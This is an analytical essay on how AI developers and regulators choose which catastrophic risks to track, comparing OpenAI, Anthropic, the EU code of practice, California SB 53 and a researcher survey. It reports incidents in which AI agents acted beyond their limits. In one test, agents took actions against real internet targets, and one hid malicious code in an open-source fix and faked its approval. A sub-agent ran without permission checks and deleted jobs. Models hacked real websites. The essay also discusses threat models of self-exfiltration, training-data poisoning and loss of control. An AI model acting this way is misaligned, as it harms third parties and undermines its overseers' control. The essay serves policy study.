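The 2023 version also had a workstream for "unknown unknowns", a continual search for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet listed. The 2025 version's nearest equivalents are its research categories and a promise to review the tracked list periodically or when significant new information arrives. A review might well find something new, but studying the five capabilities in the research categories is not the same as searching for unlisted risks. Ord gave unforeseen human-made risks the same probability as engineered pandemics, so on his estimates that search was worth having.

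### Anthropic's case for a short list

Anthropic defends a narrow focus more directly than OpenAI does. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first in a series that assesses the danger from all the company's models together. An appendix lists other risks that Anthropic's staff study, including self-harm, political bias, effects on jobs, and the use of its models in cyberattacks. For its main safety policy, though, the company thinks extra focus on a few risks will produce better safeguards and analyses than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It adds that these safeguards often partly generalise to other risks.

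This is an argument about how to get good work done, and it could be right even if most of the risk were elsewhere.

The point about generalising has some support. Security that stops a thief from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, protects against every misuse the thief might intend. Anthropic built "classifier guards", separate models that screen requests and answers in real time, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post on the security blog rud.is (2026), describes a later use for blocking classifiers. Tests before release had shown that Claude Mythos 5 was a meaningful leap in offensive cyber capability, so Anthropic limited it to invited users and released the same model to the general public, as Fable 5, only with broader classifier coverage.

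Job losses or a slow decline in people's influence over institutions may involve no harmful request for a classifier to block, and the model may be doing exactly what its paying users want.

Anthropic gives four criteria for choosing threat models:

- high potential damage combined with a high likelihood of that damage;
- a clear role for AI in adding risk beyond other technologies and background conditions;
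- scenarios that survive a comparison with history, so that kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern;
- other factors, such as whether work on one threat prepares the company for others, and whether a threat is hard to spot early and respond to in time.

The first criterion is close to expected harm, and in a footnote Anthropic defines "expected" damages by the same formula. The company says it sometimes makes rough estimates of this quantity and sometimes reasons informally. Anthropic therefore considers expected harm, which OpenAI's criteria leave out, but the appendix contains none of the estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether the chosen risks account for 95% of the total or 55%.

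The comparison with history is a sensible guard against far-fetched scenarios. It works less well for heavy-tailed harms, because a few decades of records may not contain any of the extreme events that matter most.

Anthropic's February list had four categories.

| Category | The danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups use a model to obtain known kinds of weapon | Very low but not negligible |
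| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams create new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| High-stakes sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe likelier | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps AI systems with dangerous goals to cause harm | Very low |

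The risks from sabotage and automated research can't simply be added to the other risks. In another footnote, Anthropic calculates that if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophes it made more likely. For example, if sabotage raised the chance of such a catastrophe from 4% to 6%, the extra 2 points would be half of the original 4. The eventual harm might come from a pandemic, a war or something else, so sabotage resembles what Bengio and colleagues call a risk factor.

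Automated research is an even broader category. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy behind these reports, Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make every other threat on the list "(and more)" develop very quickly. Some of those additional threats must lie outside the three domains. The February report also includes a case in which people stay in control of the AI but the speed-up disrupts power within and between nations. Counting the whole category as "loss of control" would therefore overstate the share of risk concentrated in the three domains, because some of the harm falls outside them.

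### Two lists side by side

| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | One tracked category | Two categories |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked category | No category |
| AI speeding up AI research | Tracked category | Part of automated research |
| AI systems acting against their operators | Research categories | Sabotage category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No category |
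| Persuasion | Outside the framework | No category |

Only one of the three domains, biological weapons, has its own top-level category on both lists. Anthropic's list leaves out cyberattacks, and OpenAI's covers loss of control mainly through self-improvement. Judging by these categories, the consensus looks weaker than the Frontier Model Forum reported.

Different thresholds for harm may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic treat cyber risk differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion and killed nobody would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it might not meet Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's appendix doesn't give this reason. It mentions cyberattacks only as a subject for the company's threat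 intelligence research, which monitors how people misuse its models.

### What changed during 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and then updated it four times by July. The May update revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the July update revised the one for automated research. The July version still has four thresholds, none for cyber, and the changelog entries for the four updates don't mention moving cyber.

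Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subjects but renamed sabotage "misalignment in high-stakes settings". A system is misaligned, roughly, when it acts on aims that its developers or users would reject. The rud.is post lists four threat models, while *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three because it combines chemical and biological weapons. Neither list includes cyber.

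Even so, according to rud.is, offensive cyber is the biggest single cause of change in the August report. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. The institute had turned internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source program, then used a second account to fake approval for it.

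Mainly because of this test, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", though it conceded that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". This is an example of the overlap problem, since a cyberattack raised the rating of a different category. Anthropic can count an attack on a stranger's software as misalignment if the AI system acts on its own initiative, but its list has no category for the same attack directed by a criminal.

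Anthropic does work on criminal misuse elsewhere. Its September *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cases from between December 2025 and August 2026. The company also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a cyber campaign may consist of many requests that each look harmless. Cyber risk therefore influenced the company's releases, data rules and risk ratings, even though its formal status didn't change.

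OpenAI had a formal category for cyber risk, which seems to have influenced at least one release decision. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second public list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices line up with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Manipulation overlaps heavily with the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, and loss of control now appears under its own name. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained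 the foundation of its approach and presented the new document as a response to legal requirements. The announcement contained no new estimate of how dangerous manipulation is. The two lists, published within 14 months of each other, differ at least partly because they serve different purposes.

### Tracking a risk and containing it

How much a company protects people from a risk it tracks can depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic's policy sets out measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Its conditions include that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk and that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival.

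Safeguards can also fail in a domain that a company watches closely. According to rud.is, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biology were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and held roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody noticed for eleven months.

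Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also argued that real progress towards a weapon would take weeks of repeated help. This is fairly reassuring about whether the gap led to harm, but less so about the safeguard itself. After Anthropic disclosed the gap, its risk rating for non-novel weapons also rose, though to no higher than "low".

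### Dangers that nobody has named

More basically, critics complain that companies can only test for dangers they have already thought of. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, made a version of this complaint in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They argued that a safety case based on tests relies on several assumptions, including that the developer's threat modelling is comprehensive, and that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. Even if a model passes every test for help with bioweapons and hacking, a regulator learns very little about a route to disaster that nobody has described. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate.

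The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, made a similar criticism of Anthropic's August report. The report's argument that misalignment risk is low includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", and it examines eight pathways, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. Mowshowitz thought the list useful but rejected the claim. Machine-learning researchers test a model on examples held back from its training, because good results on the training examples may not carry over to new ones. Similarly, safeguards that handle the eight dangers their designers prepared for may not handle a ninth. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic's definitions encourage people to treat the chosen threats as all the threats that matter, when they are only some of them.

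Mowshowitz also found it odd to leave cyber out of the core threat models. He could see the argument that cyber isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thought a company has to deal with it in practice.

In February, Anthropic's sabotage category included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings, but Mowshowitz reads the August threat model as excluding them. The same August report describes what may have been such a mistake, by an agent that an employee had given an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. According to rud.is, old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company found out about the incident from the deletion itself.

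That harm was small, and it would be a stretch to infer a catastrophe from it, but it shows that a failure can fall outside both the threat model and the monitoring. Mowshowitz gives another example from Anthropic's evaluations, in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic learned of this only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

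The companies don't claim that their lists are complete. Anthropic says that its reports cover its highest-priority threat models and that other teams work on other risks. OpenAI has its research categories and expects to revise its framework. A practical reply to both critics is that nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has described, so a company that waited for a complete list would never start testing. Some measures, such as restricting what agents may do and recording what they did, don't need a complete list and can help with failures that nobody predicted. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks.

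The criticism is strongest when a company uses its short list to judge total risk. In February Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low for each of its priority threat models and, with this in mind, that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, though it said the acceleration of AI progress was a caveat it found hard to analyse. But low risk in four categories implies low overall risk only if the risks outside them are also small. Anthropic had defended the short list as a way to avoid dividing its effort among too many risks, which doesn't show that the others are small.

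Testing is also becoming less reliable for some of the risks the companies have named. Axios quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect increases in ability. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's criteria, a capability too advanced for every available test would no longer be "measurable", so it would stop qualifying for tracking just as it became more dangerous. Neither company proposes this, but it shows that a criterion based on testing can be a poor guide to the size of a risk.

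### How much a list says about the size of a risk

When a company tracks a risk, it has at least found a credible way AI could cause very serious harm. Leaving a risk off the list is harder to interpret, and its meaning depends on the kind of hazard.

A company's list built to catch sudden, testable dangers is informative about those dangers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether persuasion or the gradual loss of human influence belongs among the largest risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow hazard has a 95% chance of being left off the list if it is large and a 99% chance if it is small. Someone who gave even odds that the hazard was large should lower that probability only from 50% to 49% after learning that the list omits it. For a sudden hazard with good tests available, the chance of omission might be 20% if it is large and 95% if it is small, so the same discovery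 should lower the probability from 50% to 17%.

Anthropic held back a model because of its cyber abilities, even though cyberattacks are not on the company's list of risk categories. This doesn't fit the reasoning above, by which their absence should suggest that Anthropic considers them minor, since they can be sudden and tests for them exist. Even for the hazards best suited to a list, it helps to look at what the company does as well as at its categories.

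Agreement between companies is also weaker evidence than it would be if each had developed its framework independently. OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria drew partly on Meta's framework, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. Several companies may therefore name the same domains because they borrowed from each other, and they could easily all have missed a hazard that the first framework left out.

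## The EU code of practice, which names four risks and requires a search for others

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own lists of risks, and neither list requires the company to look for others. The European Union has tried to make developers do so. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest guide so far to how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

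A company can sign the code to help show that it complies with the Act, or show this in another way. Independent experts led the drafting. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's rules on systemic risk.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

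The chapter names four "specified systemic risks", which a signatory has to assess whatever it thinks of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
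- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The first three risks correspond to the three domains. The fourth is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework three months earlier.

For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If not, it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has taken further measures and repeated the assessment.

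The chapter gives no threshold of deaths or damage for calling a risk "systemic", and no estimate of the four risks' share of total harm. The drafters selected the four using the Act's legal criteria and international practice, so the list has the same limitation as the companies' lists as evidence about whether harm is concentrated in a few risks.

### The search for other risks, step by step

A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. The procedure runs as follows:

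1. The company compiles a list of risks its model could pose, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power.
2. In doing so it takes account of general research, of what it knows about its own and similar models (including serious incidents and near misses), and of relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, and its scientific advisers.
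3. It analyses the nature and the possible sources of each risk. An appendix lists 37 sources, among them the ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and the number of people using the model.
4. It decides which of these risks are systemic, and adds the four specified ones.
5. It writes scenarios describing how each risk on the final list might come about.

Most of the narrowing happens in steps 3 and 4. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model.

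Suppose many banks build trading tools on one model, and a flaw in the model could make all the tools sell at once. The code includes economic security among its examples, so this risk belongs on the initial list. The damage could be large and would spread through many products. But if a much weaker model would have the same flaw, the model's developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it from the list, even if the crash could be severe.

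This condition resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion, but the code is otherwise open to more kinds of risk than OpenAI's framework. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of treating a risk as systemic but aren't required, so a harm that builds up over years can qualify. A risk that is hard to measure can also qualify, because companies may use other criteria for risks outside the named four when measurable tiers are unsuitable.

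The company must estimate the probability and severity of each risk on its final list. Calculating a concentration share would require a full set of these estimates in numbers, but the code also accepts verbal scores such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be added up. The AI Office receives the detailed reports, and the public gets summaries only where necessary.

The code also requires "open-ended testing" to look for unexpected behaviour. This testing comes after the company has identified its risks, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of a risk already on the list rather than to find new risks. A surprising result could still lead the company to repeat the identification step.

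### How the list changed between drafts

Earlier drafts divided risks into two tiers. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) report that the third draft, of March 2025, changed the second tier from "additional" to "optional" and moved discrimination into it. That left the four risks now in the final code on the compulsory list. Two of the three writers belonged to the working group of nearly 1,000 participants, and the other had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary staffer.

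The optional list also included privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. Much of the public criticism concerned fundamental rights, but the list also included hazards that could cause a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, such as major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure and instability in the financial system.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the digital rights group where Lazaro Cabrera works, gives the drafters' reasons. One was that the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which CDT thought the drafters had read too narrowly. The other was that different parts of the Act, along with EU laws on data protection and online platforms, deal with the optional risks better. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also mention that a participant at a workshop on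 the draft spoke of a third motive, which was to reduce the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation.

In response to the first reason, CDT argued that the Act treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. An ordinary flaw can do great damage if thousands of products inherit it. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it, which suggests that some risks to rights do grow with capability.

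On the second reason, CDT pointed out that most of the Act's protections for rights apply to finished AI systems, not the models inside them. The platform law's risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025) objected that the draft also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

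The drafters had a reasonable legal argument, since the Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. But a harm outside that definition can still be enormous. The critics wrote mainly about harms already happening to individuals, many of which would not appear in a count of deaths. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about how much catastrophic harm would come from the four risks rather than from others.

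The final code has no optional list. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk a company must consider, and the examples include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. The code also mentions concentration of power and public mental health, neither of which is on the optional list that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reproduced. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, welcomed the progress on fundamental rights but criticised closed-door talks with industry during the drafting.

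The code kept the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The experts who led the drafting also asked the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier models.

### What companies had promised to look for

Five months after the code came out, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers, from SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. A score of 0% meant that a framework didn't mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledged it, and 100% that it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others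 checked it for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks". None of the 12 companies described a process for finding risks outside its existing categories.

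The frameworks also revealed little about why companies chose their categories. Nine of the 12 monitored two to four domains, and most gave no reasons for excluding others. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.

Stelling and colleagues called mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. This weakens the claim that targeted safeguards capture most of the value. Even if loss of control accounts for much of the risk, companies can't reduce it much with safeguards that don't exist yet.

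These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company could search carefully for new risks without saying so, or promise a search and never carry it out. The benchmark was also deliberately demanding, and the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

A low score also doesn't mean that a company broke the code. The frameworks came out of voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and Stelling and colleagues didn't grade a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. Their results are best read as a baseline, showing how little companies promised to search for other risks when no regulator was yet enforcing a duty to do so.

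### California's fixed definition

California's Senate Bill 53 takes a different approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk combines numerical thresholds with three routes to harm: help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, and evasion of control. The threshold for deaths and serious injuries is 50 people, down from 100 in an earlier version described in a California State Assembly analysis. In the final text, which AGORA reproduces, the serious crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. The law excludes some risks that would otherwise meet the definition, including those from information already publicly accessible in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

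| | EU code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Timing | Can be sudden or gradual | Single incident |
| Named risks or routes | Four | Three |
| Other risks | The company must search for them | Outside the definition |

California's definition is narrower even within the three domains. Read literally, it excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal supervises the model throughout. The EU code would cover a large attack of that kind, because its cyber category includes making such attacks easier for malicious people. California's definition also excludes mass manipulation unless it involves one of the three routes, such as a model committing fraud on its own.

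Precise wording helps enforcement because a court can apply "more than 50 people" far more easily than "significant impact". Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and Stelling and colleagues note that violations can bring fines of up to $1 million.

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's law may become outdated. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but this review doesn't include that of catastrophic risk.

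### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reported that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Later that month, the Commission sent developers its first requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

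The European Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, noted that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

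By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but was still assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations may not get far, because both incidents happened during testing and the AI Act exempts research.

So far this gives very little evidence of whether companies carry out the open-ended search. The published questions mostly concern loss of control, cyber risk and general security. None covers which other risks a company considered or why it rejected them, though the question about changes to risk assessment comes close. The scientific panel's work plan also follows the four named risks, but adds "socio-technical risks" alongside manipulation.

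The AI Office may be checking the search in private, since signatories have to give it their unredacted frameworks. To do this, it would need staff who can tell a thorough search from a superficial one. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting warned that no one at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and asked for a unit to do it. Uuk summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations.

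The one public clue about the search for other risks is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the four named risks and no fifth. OpenAI may have searched and found nothing else that met the definition, or it may not have searched very hard. The framework also shows that naming a risk can have an effect, because OpenAI put manipulation back on one of its formal lists after the EU put it on the compulsory list.

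### How well the compromise works

The code names four risks that no signatory can ignore, which suits people who favour targeted safeguards, and requires signatories to look for others, which suits people worried about the long tail. In practice, the first requirement is much stronger. A company that identifies a fifth risk has to write scenarios for it, estimate it and show that it is acceptable, and may have to delay a model. It avoids all of this if it finds nothing, and outsiders can't see which risks it rejected.

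The value of searching for other risks depends on how much the search finds. In a hypothetical case, 20% of the total risk lies outside the four named categories, the search finds a quarter of that, and safeguards halve whatever risk they address. Safeguards for the risks found by the search then remove 2.5% of the total risk, while safeguards for the four categories remove 40%. If 60% of the risk lies outside the four categories, the figures are 7.5% and 20%. Naming the largest known risks still reduces the total more, even though most of the risk lies elsewhere, because the search misses three quarters of it.

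This supports putting the named risks first, but encouraging a better search could take little effort. The Commission could require companies to publish the risks they considered and rejected, with their reasons. Other researchers could then challenge the omissions, and regulators could compare the lists.

Publication wouldn't help with large harms from the widespread use of ordinary capabilities, because a company can correctly reject those under the code's definition. The drafters expected other laws to deal with many such harms. If CDT is right about the gaps in those laws, some of these harms will have no regulator.

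## The 2020 survey of researchers on how an AI catastrophe would happen

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the results of a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, most of them at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Each of the 75 who replied assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". Companies and regulators list the risks they worry about but don't estimate each one's share of the total, which this survey comes closer to doing.

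The question is conditional: given a catastrophe, which cause? In symbols,

P(cause | catastrophe) = P(catastrophe from that cause) ÷ P(catastrophe)

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and war accounts for 15% of it, the chance of an AI catastrophe through war is 1.5%. A sceptic and a pessimist can therefore agree on the shares even if their estimates of the total chance are very different. If all existential catastrophes are about equally bad, the concentration share is the sum of the conditional probabilities of the causes in the three domains.

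### The five scenarios

| Scenario | What happens | Nearest domain |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value | Loss of control |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | Loss of control |
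| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence | Loss of control, loosely |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened | None |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, outside a war of that kind | Biological and cyber, in part |

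The first scenario takes its name from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the next two come from a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the third scenario with an AI system told to reduce the crime rate. The system might make crimes harder to report and then deceive anyone who could close the loophole.

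### A flat average and opinionated respondents

Respondents rated no named scenario as clearly more likely than the others. The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

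The six medians add up to between 70% and 83%. Medians need not add up to 100% even when each respondent's answers do, as an invented example with three respondents shows.

| | Cause A | Cause B | Cause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Respondent 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Respondent 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medians sum to 30% because just one respondent gave each cause a high figure, and one high figure out of three doesn't raise the median. The three respondents' totals for A and B together are 90%, 90% and 20%, so the median total is 90%, although the separate medians for A and B add up to only 20%. Similarly, in the real survey, the median total for the three misaligned-AI scenarios was 50%, while their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

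The example also shows that a group's average can be the same for every cause even when nobody in the group thinks the causes are equally likely. In the survey, 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Still, respondents disagreed less than if they had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. In that case, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points, compared with the actual 9 to 18 points, depending on the option.

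A flat average could mean that the risk is spread across many causes, or that one or two causes account for nearly all of it and researchers disagree about which. In either case, a government that can't tell which researchers are right should spread its effort for now. But if one or two causes do dominate, research that identifies them would be very valuable, because the government could then move its money there.

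### How much falls inside the three domains

Assigning 15% to each named scenario and 25% to "other" gives a rough breakdown that is close to the reported means and adds up to 100%. Loss of control then gets 45%, near the 50% that the median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios together. Misuse and war get 15% each.

The three domains' share depends on how an analyst sorts the scenarios. The halves in this table are assumptions, because respondents did not split misuse or "other" any further.

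| What counts as the three domains | Share |
|---|---|
| All three misaligned-AI scenarios and all misuse | 60% |
| The same, but only half of misuse | 52.5% |
| The same, but only half of misuse and without easy-to-measure goals | 37.5% |
| All three misaligned-AI scenarios, all misuse and half of "other" | 72.5% |

There is good reason to count only part of the misuse category. Astral Codex Ten includes in it bioweapons, a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever, and billionaires who turn themselves into a permanent oligarchy. A filter that blocks help with pathogens would not prevent the last two.

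The easy-to-measure scenario may not count as loss of control. People do lose the ability to steer events, but gradually, as AI systems improve the numbers people told them to improve. A company that tests for sudden or irreversible harm, as OpenAI does, could easily miss it.

Some of the share given to war might belong in the three domains, since a war could end in the release of a biological weapon. But for the three domains to account for 90% of the risk, they would have to include all of misuse and three-quarters of what respondents put under war and "other". The survey is compatible with the three domains holding most of the risk, but it gives little support to the idea that the remaining risk is small.

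These averages give each respondent equal weight, however likely that person thought a catastrophe was. According to Astral Codex Ten, estimates of the overall chance ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and attributes 90% of it to loss of control, while another puts it at 1% and attributes 20% to loss of control. The simple average of their shares is 55%. Weighting each share by that researcher's estimate of the overall chance gives 89%, because almost all the risk comes from the first researcher's estimate. Clarke and colleagues published only a summary, which doesn't pair respondents' overall estimates with their shares, so weighting the answers this way could raise or lower the 45%.

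### Why "other" got the largest share

Part of the probability on "other" probably reflects real hazards. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and Clarke and colleagues report that most had no public write-up at the time. In *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), Clarke set out a wider range of dangers than the survey had named. In one, competition gradually leaves people powerless without any AI system seizing control. In another, humanity uses AI to lock in mediocre values or institutions for a very long time. Clarke also included conflicts between powerful AI systems, in which one might threaten to create large numbers of suffering digital minds. Clarke didn't say that these dangers came from the survey responses, but they are examples of what "other" could have covered.

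The survey's format may also have inflated the figure, because "other" can include any number of scenarios but is compared with individual named ones. As with the "other" row in Ord's table, each scenario it includes might look minor if listed separately.

People dividing probability among listed options also tend towards equal shares. With six options an equal share is 16.7%, and the means for the five named scenarios are all within two points of that. Individual respondents held strong views, so they didn't simply split the total evenly, but a weaker tendency to do so could still have moved the averages. People also often give too little probability to possibilities that a list doesn't name, so the 25% for unnamed scenarios could be too low.

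In a reply to a reader, the researchers who ran the survey said they had told respondents not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. A respondent who had never thought much about war might have left that scenario blank or moved its probability to "other".

The survey also defined a catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* noted that this technically included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented, had anyone built one. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions. Respondents who read the definition that way had a reason to put more under "other", because none of the five scenarios covers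 a failure to build useful AI in time.

### Overlapping scenarios

The shares can be treated as parts of a whole only if each catastrophe belongs to just one scenario. Clarke and colleagues excluded some cases from their descriptions. Misuse, for example, left out any war that would not have happened without AI. But several respondents still pointed out that the scenarios overlapped. If an AI system seeking influence provoked a war between two countries, respondents could reasonably have classified it under different scenarios.

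In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), Clarke described how hard this was to fix. The team had tested the questions on about ten people, who thought aloud as they answered. When one tester suggested changing whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, the next suggested changing it back. Clarke suspected that respondents also differed on which details had to hold for a scenario to count. Such differences can be "silent", meaning that the survey team combines the answers without realising that respondents understood the question differently.

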